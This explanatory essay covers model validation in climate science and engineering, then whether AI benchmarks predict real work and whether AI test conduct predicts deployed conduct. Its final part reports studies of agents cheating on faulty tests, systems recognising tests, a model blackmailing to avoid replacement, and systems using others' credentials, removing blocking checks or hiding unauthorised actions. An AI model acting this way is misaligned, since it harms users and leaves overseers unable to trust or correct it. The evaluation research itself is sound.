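There were good reasons for this practice, which critics called "model democracy". The average of all the models often matched observations better than any single model did, because some errors cancelled out. As Knutti and colleagues (2017) wrote, scientists had no agreed way to turn a score for matching observations into a measure of skill at predicting the future. Equal weighting also had a political advantage, because it spared the IPCC from calling any country's leading model inferior.

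The CMIP6 models made it hard to defend weighting all models equally. In *#NotAllModels* (2021), the climate modeller Gavin Schmidt describes them as better than their predecessors at simulating the Southern Ocean, sea ice, rainfall and recurring patterns of natural variation. But their climate sensitivities varied much more. Of 50 models, only 23 were within the IPCC's new likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C, and eight were above 5 °C. Most of those eight came from highly respected groups and simulated the present climate very well. Three were from Britain's Hadley Centre, so equal weighting counted three very high sensitivities from one institution.

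Hausfather, Marvel and colleagues (2022) write in *Climate simulations* that the new models treated ice, water and clouds in more sophisticated ways, and that it was hard to predict how such improvements would affect a model's sensitivity. A model might get better at simulating today's clouds but worse at simulating how clouds respond to warming, as happened with CESM2.

Scientists already had reasons to doubt sensitivities above 5 °C. In 2020 a large review led by Steven Sherwood combined the temperature record, evidence from ancient climates and studies of individual processes such as cloud formation. It put the sensitivity between 2.6 and 4.1 °C with 66% probability, and between 2.2 and 4.9 °C with 90% probability. Researchers then tested the new models on the disputed question of how fast the world warms as greenhouse gases increase. One test used the years 1981 to 2017, when greenhouse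 gases increased a lot and other influences changed relatively little, so aerosol cooling could mask less of any excessive warming. Many of the most sensitive models did badly.

The IPCC's 2021 report therefore estimated future warming in a new way:

1. It took three studies that had compared the models with observed warming and had given less weight, or none, to those that did poorly.
2. It averaged the three resulting ranges.
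3. It ran a very simple climate model, known as an emulator, with settings that matched its own assessment of climate sensitivity. That assessment used much the same kinds of evidence as Sherwood's review.
4. It averaged the emulator's range with the range from the three studies.

This method gave a warming of 2.4 to 4.8 °C between 1995–2014 and 2081–2100 under very high emissions. The IPCC called this range "very likely" (at least 90% probable), whereas the old method would have supported only "likely". *Future Global Climate*, the chapter by Lee, Marotzke and colleagues, notes that no earlier IPCC report had explicitly combined projections and observations in this way to estimate warming.

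The temperature record influenced the three studies and the emulator, so averaging their ranges was sensible. Multiplying the ranges as if they were independent evidence would have counted the record more than once.

Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle 'hot models'* (2022) reports that, with this change, the IPCC's estimates for 2100 were 0.2 to 0.7 °C lower than the plain average of the new models, depending on emissions. However, Lee and colleagues attribute about half of the increase in warming since the previous generation of models to stronger forcing in scenarios that were supposed to be comparable, rather than to the new models' sensitivity.

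Scientists applied the extra tests after these models gave results that looked implausible, so they may have tested them harder because they disliked the results. A model that gave the expected answer for bad reasons might have escaped notice. But the tests compared models with observations, and a model could also fail by warming too little. A greater weakness, as Schmidt notes, is that modellers had tuned at least one of the most sensitive models, CESM2, to past warming. This is one reason it helps that the emulator's settings also reflected evidence from ancient climates.

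The IPCC stopped weighting models equally for global temperature, ocean warming and sea level, but it still gave the sensitive models equal weight for most other quantities because it had no reliable way to choose between models. For example, it used every available model to estimate that rainfall over land would increase by 0.9% to 12.9% with very high emissions. A model that warms too quickly may still be a good guide to rainfall in a world that is 2 °C warmer. Researchers therefore look at each model in the year it reaches 2 °C of warming, which might be 2040 in one and 2055 in another. This method is imperfect because rainfall can also depend on how fast the warming happened and where the air is polluted. The most sensitive models are also useful for studying unlikely but dangerous outcomes, since a sensitivity above 5 °C cannot be ruled out.

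Many people who use climate models had no part in building or testing them. A crop scientist who downloads all the CMIP6 results and averages them may not know that the IPCC no longer does this for temperature. Hausfather, Marvel and colleagues warned that "worse than we thought" findings often came from the most sensitive models. They suggested using only models that, when carbon dioxide rises by 1% a year, have warmed by 1.4 to 2.2 °C by the time it doubles. This removes about 40% of the models and closely reproduces the IPCC's warming estimates. In *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, Wallis (2026) raises a similar difficulty about datasets, which is that adequacy for purpose may be a poor way to judge them when the people who produce them are not those who use them.

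### How engineers handle untested conditions

Engineers often have to use a model where they can't test it. In a 2002 review of the simulation of flowing air and liquids, William Oberkampf and Timothy Trucano of Sandia National Laboratories distinguished the validation domain, the conditions in which experiments have tested the model, from the application domain, the conditions in which people intend to use it. The two may overlap completely, partly or not at all. The less they overlap, the more a prediction depends on the model's physics and on engineers' judgement.

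A prediction can be outside the validation domain even if each of its conditions has been tested separately. Suppose engineers have tested a model of a wing at high speed with the wing level, and at low speed with the wing tilted steeply. They have covered the full range of speeds and angles but have no evidence about a steep tilt at high speed, when the air may flow differently.

Nuclear weapons are an extreme case. The United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, after more than a thousand tests. For decades afterwards, its weapons laboratories had to judge, without detonating any, whether the weapons would still work. Most of the tests had been of fairly new weapons, but the ones in storage kept getting older. Radioactive decay slowly damages the plutonium, and the explosives and plastics around it deteriorate too.

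The laboratories narrowed the gap from both sides. They tested parts of a weapon separately, for example by using ordinary explosives to crush a metal that resembles plutonium but can't produce a nuclear explosion, and taking X-ray pictures as it collapsed. They also made plutonium age many times faster than normal by adding a more radioactive form of it, then measured how its properties changed. And they avoided redesigning weapons more than necessary, so that the weapons in storage stayed close to the ones that had been tested. (Cutting emissions has a similar side benefit, because it keeps the climate closer to conditions in which scientists have been able to test their models.)

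Testing parts separately works best if engineers decide beforehand how accurate the model of each part must be. Parker gives the example of requiring a part's simulated output to be within 5% of the measured value. Even if every part passes, the tests may miss a problem that arises only when the parts work together.

Engineers then compare the remaining uncertainty with the safety margin:

Confidence ratio = margin / uncertainty

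Suppose the first stage of a weapon must release at least 100 units of energy to set off the second. The model predicts 130, with an uncertainty of 15. The margin is 30, so the ratio of margin to uncertainty is 2. If ageing lowers the prediction to 120 and raises the uncertainty to 25, the ratio falls to 0.8, and the engineers can no longer be confident that the weapon will work. They could do more experiments to reduce the uncertainty, or replace parts to restore the margin.

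The uncertainty is the hardest number to justify, because it has to cover errors in conditions that nobody has tested, including any process missing from the model. A large margin makes this less of a problem. If the model predicts 130 units, it could be wrong by 25 and still be adequate for deciding whether the second stage will ignite, though it would be a poor way to measure exactly how much energy the first stage releases.

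## Whether AI test scores predict performance at real work

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method for scoring the answers. Companies use benchmarks to compare AI systems, but an employer considering one for a job wants to know how well it will do that job. Anyone who predicts this from a test score is using the benchmark as a model of the job. In Oberkampf and Trucano's terms, the test tasks are the validation domain and the job is the application domain.

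The AI system is the same in a test and at work. But a test usually states the task clearly and supplies everything needed, and a program marks the answer. At work, the system may have to find out what people want, search through years of files and satisfy a colleague who never wrote down what counts as good.

### How METR measures a time horizon

It is hard to tell from a benchmark score of 70% what work a system can do. METR, a research group in Berkeley, California, therefore measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI system's time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the system is predicted to complete with a given probability, usually 50%. METR measures it in four steps:

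1. It pays experts to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as √(1 × 4) = 2 hours.
2. It runs the AI system six times on each task, and reviewers look for runs in which the system cheated.
3. It fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the system's success at tasks of different lengths.
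4. It finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

One way to write the curve is

Probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% time horizon and k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose that h is 2 hours and k is 1. The system then has an 80% chance of completing a 30-minute task, 50% for a 2-hour task and 20% for an 8-hour task. For a 99% chance, the task would have to take a person little more than a minute. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks and a few faulty ones could spoil the result.

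The horizon measures how difficult tasks are, not how long the AI system works on them. Systems are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. A 2-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a system has an even chance of completing every 2-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always completed about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Something besides length clearly makes tasks hard for AI systems, and if it is more common at work than in the test, the curve won't accurately predict performance at work.

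### Why estimates above 16 hours were unreliable

To find where the curve crosses 50%, METR needs some tasks that the system usually fails. By early 2026 it was running out of them. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the system could solve some of the hardest tasks in the suite. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

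In January, METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. In May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable even with the enlarged suite.

Longer tasks are hard to add. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and few experienced programmers can take weeks away from their jobs. Lee also points out that people find it hard to judge even human work on projects of that length.

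### What the test tasks leave out

Most of METR's tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained and have clear success criteria that a program can check. The people METR hires come to each task without knowing the project, so METR compares a 2-hour task to what a new employee could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time.

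Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's benchmark indicates almost nothing about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. Much of the evidence comes from METR's original 2025 paper, which listed ways in which its tasks differ from real ones. For example, a single mistake rarely has serious consequences, and the tasks require no coordination with other people or AI systems. METR scored the longer tasks for such "messiness", and no AI system in the paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Today's systems are far more capable, but the paper also found that systems did worse on messier tasks.

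Witkin also objects to METR's measurements of how long the tasks take humans. For 97 of the tasks in the original suite, METR had 286 successful human attempts, about three per task, and many were by people from its employees' professional network. METR paid them by the hour, which rewarded slowness, but it also paid bonuses for speed. Separately, by Witkin's count, about a third of the task groups he could check had published solutions, which AI systems may have seen in training.

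These faults affect the results in different ways. If every human time is double what it should be, so is every horizon, but their growth rate is unaffected. If the error is larger for long tasks, the growth rate is wrong too. Published solutions could also distort the trend if later systems have memorised more of them.

The transport formula shows how much the mix of tasks can change an AI system's success rate. Suppose a system completes 80% of tidy 2-hour tasks and 20% of messy ones. If 90% of a benchmark's tasks are tidy, the system will score 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74%. In a job where only 30% of tasks are tidy, it will complete 38% of them all. An employer could correct for this by counting the messy tasks in the job, but only if the benchmark included enough messy tasks to measure the system's 20% success rate on them.

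METR has also found that AI systems do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems in open-source software, a system solves a problem if its code passes a set of automatic tests. METR's *Notes* report that the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the passing code written by recent AI systems. If a system solves 80% of the problems by this measure, maintainers might therefore accept only about 40% of its work as submitted. Maintainers also send back code written by people, and METR notes that more guidance or human feedback could improve the AI systems' results.

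### Epoch's test on its own staff's work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried to measure performance at real work directly by giving AI systems its employees' tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the first version of this test, published in October. That version included six AI systems and 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch scored the results against the standards it applies to its staff.

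The best systems, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for changes. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the AI systems it was testing too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a major finding about those systems' abilities. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's graphics but produced a chart too crowded to read easily. The systems did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that needed judgement.

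Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer systems, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest scorers on its index of general AI capability. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six systems met the standard for an employee.

A system can meet most of the requirements and still complete almost no tasks. Suppose a task has ten requirements and the system's chance of meeting each is independent of the others:

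| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 97% | 74% |

Real mistakes aren't independent, but a larger test, AA-Briefcase, shows the same pattern. It simulates projects lasting several weeks, with thousands of emails, meeting transcripts and other files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5 met more of the requirements than any other system but met all of them on only 3% of the tasks. The table also suggests that steady progress on single requirements may produce almost no acceptable work for a long time and then quickly produce a lot of it.

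Epoch's results are good evidence about the systems it tested, since the tasks and the standard came from a real workplace. They are weaker evidence about what share of Epoch's work AI can do. Epoch removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If testers keep removing tasks that AI systems have mastered, the average score may stay low while the systems take over more of the job. Eleven tasks from one small organisation are also a narrow sample.

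AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a similar test of a harder task, run by researchers at Princeton and elsewhere. They asked researchers who had written two unpublished papers to write down their research questions, then gave AI systems six days and thousands of dollars to answer them. The researchers who had supplied the questions reviewed the resulting papers and rejected both. The systems had proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, but soon abandoned them on the basis of poor or artificial data, and finished with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent. Because the original work was unpublished, the systems could not have memorised the answers. But there were only two cases, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach.

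### Being right once and being right every time

An employer also needs to know whether a system that succeeds today will succeed tomorrow at nearly the same task. On about a third of METR's tasks near GPT-5's time horizon, the model succeeded on some runs and failed on others, so a single success does not guarantee that it will succeed again.

Even rare mistakes add up over many attempts. If a system has a 97% chance of being right each time, and its mistakes are independent, it will be right five times in a row 86% of the time. In a job with 20 such steps, where one mistake spoils the result, it would succeed only 54% of the time. A human worker or AI system that notices and corrects mistakes along the way can do much better.

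### OpenAI's research tasks

AI companies can observe their systems at work on a much larger scale. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often AI systems completed, without help, the research tasks that the company's staff gave them. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

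The success rate varied greatly with the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring the training of new AI systems, 35% for launching that training, and 25% for writing the code that runs finished systems for users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication and 58% for analysis. A single time horizon for "research" would be a poor guide to success at any of these kinds of work.

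These are real tasks, but researchers chose which ones to hand over. If they choose more ambitious tasks as the systems improve, the success rate will understate the progress. It will overstate what the systems can do if researchers withhold tasks they expect to go badly.

Deciding what counts as success is also difficult. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI's earlier charts, published in September, left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If 40 tasks succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear, leaving out the unclear ones gives a success rate of 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, OpenAI also found that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. The November figures are for tasks completed unaided.

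### Levels and trends

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam argues from the OpenAI figures and similar ones from Google that the benchmarks are badly misleading. Naam estimates that AI systems at Google complete 80% of tasks that take a person about nine minutes. For OpenAI, the figure is about 16 minutes, after an upward adjustment for unclear or impossible tasks and faulty tools. The task lengths extrapolated from general capability scores are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

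Part of this gap comes from a difference in units. Naam accepts that an expert might do one of METR's tasks up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled people METR hires. If the full factor of ten applied, a 33-fold gap would shrink to about threefold. The longer horizons in the comparison are also predictions, not measurements. They assume that every five-point gain on Epoch's capability index doubles the 80% horizon, so some of the error may come from that assumption rather than from METR's tests.

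METR expects horizons for different kinds of valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, and it doesn't claim that the horizons in its tests match those at real work. But when it measured horizons in other fields, it found similar exponential growth from different starting points. If the horizon at work were always a tenth of the horizon in the test, it would grow just as fast but lag by 3.3 doublings, or about two years at one doubling every seven months.

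Naam's more serious objection is that the ratio is not constant. The length of task that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. If the ratio does change, test scores predict neither the level of performance at real work nor its trend.

OpenAI's figures partly support both sides. METR's curve can be fitted to them by treating the two groups of tasks as if they took 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric middle of each range:

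| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Success at 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success at 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, slightly faster than the six or seven months Lee gives for METR's benchmark. The 80% horizon hardly grew. On METR's own tasks the two horizons have grown at similar rates, but at OpenAI the curve seems to have become flatter. Systems began to complete many more of the long tasks while still failing a fair number of short ones.

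This calculation is reasonable evidence about the 50% horizon, which is close to the lengths of the tasks in the data, but weak evidence about the 80% horizon, which is much shorter than those tasks. Rounding in the percentages alone could put October's figure between about 12 and 21 minutes. Researchers may also have handed over different kinds of tasks in October than in March.

Researchers could settle much of this by giving several generations of AI systems both the benchmark and the same large sample of real tasks, drawn at random from a workplace's records before anyone considered whether an AI could do them. Human completion times would come from people who already knew the projects. Reviewers would judge the work without knowing whether a person or an AI had done it, and the results would include uncertain cases and tasks that systems had already mastered. METR's update of 20 November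 2026 goes part of the way, with longer and more open-ended tasks, some of which need judgement.

Suppose the benchmark horizon then quadrupled. If the horizon at work also roughly quadrupled, at both 50% and 80% success, METR would be right that the trend carries over to real work, even if the two horizons were very different in length. If the 80% horizon at work grew by only half, Naam would be right about any job in which mistakes have serious consequences, even if the 50% horizon had quadrupled.

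## Whether an AI system's conduct in tests predicts its conduct in use

An employer who gives an AI system access to company files needs to know whether it can do the job, and also whether it might delete records without being asked or hide a failure. Developers test for such conduct before releasing a system, and use the results to predict how it will behave with real users. But systems with the same score may behave quite differently outside the tests.

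### Identical training, different behaviour

A number called the random seed determines the many random choices made in training a neural network. Changing the seed produces a slightly different network from the same data and program. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, used this to study how networks from the same training procedure can differ. They repeatedly ran training procedures good enough for commercial products, varying only details like the seed, for tasks such as recognising images, reading medical scans and processing language. The resulting networks did about equally well on data held out from training.

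The researchers then gave the networks stress tests. Some scored a network separately on different groups of people, some used data that differed from the training data in a known way, such as noisy images, and some changed one detail of an input to see whether the answer changed. In every application, the results now varied between networks. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many networks that are equally good on held-out data.

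Suppose every cow in a collection of photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand. One network learns to recognise the animals by their shape and another by the ground. Both label all the held-out photographs correctly, because those come from the same collection, but only the first recognises a cow on a beach. The random seed used in training may determine which network a developer gets.

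Underspecification differs from the more familiar fault in which a network relies on a misleading feature because it improves the score. For example, a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they thought cancerous. The marks helped to predict the diagnosis in the training data, so a network that ignored them would have scored worse, and every copy should learn to use them. With underspecification, a network that relies on the right features can score just as well as the others, so the developer cannot identify it by its held-out score.

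The language networks in the 2020 study were much smaller than today's, and training one of the largest current systems dozens of times to compare the copies would be very expensive. Later evidence on such systems comes mostly from comparing different systems, or one system in different situations. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) programming problems that tempted them to cheat. Two OpenAI systems, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 Terra, cheated in 9% and 17% of cases respectively, a difference that could be due to chance with 78 agents in each group. After seeing one cheat that had earned a teammate a pass, they cheated in 86% and 58% of cases. The two systems differ in far more than a seed, so this is not strictly underspecification, but the first pair of scores alone would have given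 a developer no reason to expect the second pair.

### Behaviour too rare to appear in a test

Even if users behave exactly like the testers, there are far more of them. When a system has a probability p of misbehaving each time, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean test leaves reasonably open:

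(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is one in 1,000. If people then use the system a billion times, up to a million failures would be consistent with the test. If the true rate were one in ten million, the test would have had a 99.97% chance of finding no failures, yet a billion uses would produce about 100. Lowering the limit to one in a billion would take three billion trials without a failure.

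Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how probable a harmful answer is for each request, instead of just recording whether one appeared. This gives more information per trial, because an AI system's answers vary and a request it refuses today may succeed on the thousandth attempt. The researchers then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of requests increases.

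The method relies on a result from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and other maxima. Each request gets a score:

Score = −log(−log p)

where p is the probability of the harmful answer. For many distributions, the highest score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests. Jones and colleagues fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. An imaginary case shows what this means for the probabilities themselves:

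| Number of requests | Probability for the riskiest request | As a power of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 | −6 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 | −4 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 460 | −2.7 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 60 | −1.8 |

Each tenfold increase in requests shrinks the exponent by a third. A developer who tested 1,000 requests might never see the harmful answer but could still predict that some users would soon get it.

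To test the method, the researchers used an AI system to write 100,000 requests about each of 19 dangerous substances. They made forecasts from up to 1,000 of the requests and compared them with what happened in sets of 10,000 to 90,000. Overall, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure, rising to 86% when they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. But the tested method's forecasts were wrong by a factor of about 50 on average, so some must have been very inaccurate. In most of the experiments, the researchers used a stand-in for a harmful answer, such as one particular sentence, because its probability takes little compute to calculate.

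The forecasts also assume that requests in the test and in use come from the same source. The simulated attackers did not learn from their failures, whereas determined people would. If misbehaviour depends on a circumstance that none of the test requests contains, the ten highest scores may show no sign of it.

### The company of other agents

One such circumstance is the presence of other AI agents. Companies increasingly let agents work in teams and read each other's work, but usually test them alone. Vaid's study consisted of 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to write a program that would pass a set of tests, but one test was faulty and correct code failed it. An agent could honestly submit correct code anyway or report the fault, or it could break its instructions and cheat by writing code designed to pass the faulty test.

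Agents based on GPT-5.6 Luna, another OpenAI system, cheated 7% of the time when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of every agent's submissions, marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw only honest work in the record, 4% cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw an accepted cheat.

If one agent in ten sees an accepted cheat, these figures give an overall cheating rate of 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 94% = 13%. The rate would keep rising, because the new cheats would enter the record too. Testing agents in isolation could not have revealed this, just as years of steady inflation could not show how people would respond to a lasting rise.

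Part of the effect came from the team instructions rather than from teammates. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of the agents in teams cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 agents in teams that had an empty record and instructions without that sentence.

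Catching a cheat only partly deterred other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw them still cheated. Telling agents that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Warnings from honest teammates worked better when nobody had accepted the cheat. In one experiment with a single cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

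Vaid suggests that agents treat the acceptance of a cheat as permission, and the experiments that changed only the label support this. But the record also showed agents a way to pass a test that no correct program could pass, which may be why many copied even rejected cheats.

The experiments show that conduct can change a great deal with the surroundings, but they don't show how often this happens in ordinary use, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbours, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But on a second problem, none of 3,055 agents in the same networks cheated. Conduct also depended on the AI system. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat,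 so by the 3/n rule, its rate of cheating in that situation is probably below 4%.

### Tests that an AI system recognises

Some AI systems notice signs that they are being tested, such as an email from a company that does not exist or an obstacle that seems too convenient. Researchers measure how often a system takes a conversation for a test, and how often its written reasoning considers what the evaluators want or how they will score it, which OpenAI calls metagaming. Both measures can miss cases. Anthropic found signs of recognition in some of its simulated deployments and chose its main examples from runs without such signs, but acknowledged that a system might recognise a test without mentioning it in writing.

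If a system can recognise tests, a clean record can be very weak evidence of how it will behave in use. A careless system might break a rule in half of the situations it takes to be real, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises none of ten tests, it has about one chance in a thousand of passing them all. If it has a 90% chance of recognising each test, it has about a 60% chance of passing all ten. A system that always follows the rule passes in either case, so it is about 1,000 times as likely as the careless system to pass all ten tests in the first case, but only about 1.7 times as likely in the second.

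An AI system may behave worse when it thinks it is being tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that systems with high rates of metagaming respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI's experiments suggest that the gap is partly explained by what a system thinks the test is measuring, and Hsu and Arnesen found something similar when they told systems the purpose of a test. For instance, a system that thinks a warning is part of a puzzle may try to get round it. Systems that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so an evaluator could use the scores to judge which of two systems was more likely to respect warnings, but not how often either would.

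An AI system can also mistake real use for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude systems gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during hacking tests built by an outside company. The instructions said that the system was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Actions that would have been harmless in the simulation therefore affected real computers.

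### Replaying real conversations

Evaluators can make a test harder to recognise by building it from real use. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI, whose forecasts came up at the start, took this approach. Their study covered roughly 1.3 million conversations and four AI systems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. For one system, GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI registered predictions for 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour, such as lying about the use of tools, before the researchers looked at the data from real use. Like the forecast of Pinatubo's cooling, these predictions could not have been adjusted to fit the results.

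Williams and colleagues concentrated on behaviours whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one release and the next. Assuming that nothing will change gives poor forecasts for these behaviours. Replaying conversations gave a smaller error than that assumption in 8 of 11 cases, and a smaller error than tests with deliberately difficult prompts in all 4 cases compared. The first result is encouraging but not overwhelming, because a method no better than its rival would have the smaller error in at least 8 of 11 cases about 11% of the time. For GPT-5.4, forecasts from replayed conversations got the direction of change right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts.

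The systems also recognised the replayed conversations as tests about as rarely as they mistook real conversations for tests, and much less often than they recognised ordinary tests. That removes one difference between test and use, but others remain:

- The earlier messages in a replayed conversation include answers from an older system. In real use the new system would have written those itself, and the user might have replied differently.
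- People use a more capable system for new tasks, which are missing from the old conversations.
- When an agent uses tools, another AI system has to invent the tools' responses, and mistakes in these can give the test away.
- A behaviour that never appeared in 1.3 million conversations could still occur about twice in every million, or some 2,300 times in a billion.

The method seems best suited to predicting the frequency of fairly common faults soon after a release.

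### What tests have caught

A failed test is often more informative than a passed one, because it proves that the system can behave badly in at least one situation and developers can then look for the cause. OpenAI uses AI "auditors" that repeatedly alter tasks and surroundings to provoke misbehaviour. The company reports that the auditors have caught systems using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing replacement records without telling the user.

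In a 2025 test, Claude Opus 4 was given a fictional company's emails, which revealed a plan to replace it. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026) reports that in one version it tried to blackmail an executive in 96 of 100 runs. The scenario left it few alternatives, so the figure is weak evidence of how often blackmail would occur in ordinary use. Anthropic later changed its training, and several newer systems never attempted blackmail in the same test, though Anthropic warned that these systems might have had prior knowledge of it. A follow-up with different scenarios found other faults. In one scenario, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro took unauthorised actions in 19 of 20 runs and concealed 11 of them.

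Tests had also given some warning of the four hacking incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the first three partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had already described both tendencies in the documents it publishes with new systems. The tests had revealed these tendencies, but not when or how they would cause trouble.

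A hundred passes in a test situation make it unlikely that a system misbehaves more than 3% of the time in that situation, which is enough to reject the hypothesis that it does so routinely. That may be all a developer needs for a fault such as an occasional rude answer, but it is not enough for a fault that could cause a catastrophe the first time it appears.

### A risk that is low because capabilities are limited

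Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning a tendency to act against the intentions of the people responsible for them. One reason it gives is that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. Anthropic bases this judgment on its experience with earlier systems, its experiments with training designed to go wrong, the way it trained the current systems, and its test results. Another reason is that the systems probably lack the ability to do much harm in secret, even if they tried.

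Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July, but mainly because the systems had limited capabilities rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples missing from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

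The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during the company's checks.

The reviewers' reasoning implies that the same test results could accompany a much higher risk a year later. A crude formula shows why:

Risk = chance that the system attempts serious harm × chance that it is able to succeed × chance that safeguards fail

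Suppose that tests of conduct can only show the first chance to be below 10%, that the second is 0.1% because the system is not very capable, and that the third is 50%. The risk is then at most 1 in 20,000. If a later system has a 20% chance of being able to succeed, and the other two figures stay the same, the limit rises to 1 in 100. Its conduct in tests may be no worse than before. The low risk came from the second number, and developers are working hard to raise it. (A more capable system may also be better at recognising tests and evading safeguards, which would weaken the other two figures.)

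METR's reviews have relied on AI systems' limited capabilities since at least 2025. That year, METR thought that Claude Opus 4 could in theory be doing a good deal of misaligned reasoning that was not obvious from the tests, but considered this unlikely given experience with earlier systems and Opus 4's limited abilities. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case about another danger, that AI systems might automate research and development. It judged the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate, but accepted the conclusion because other evidence indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do such work in the key fields.

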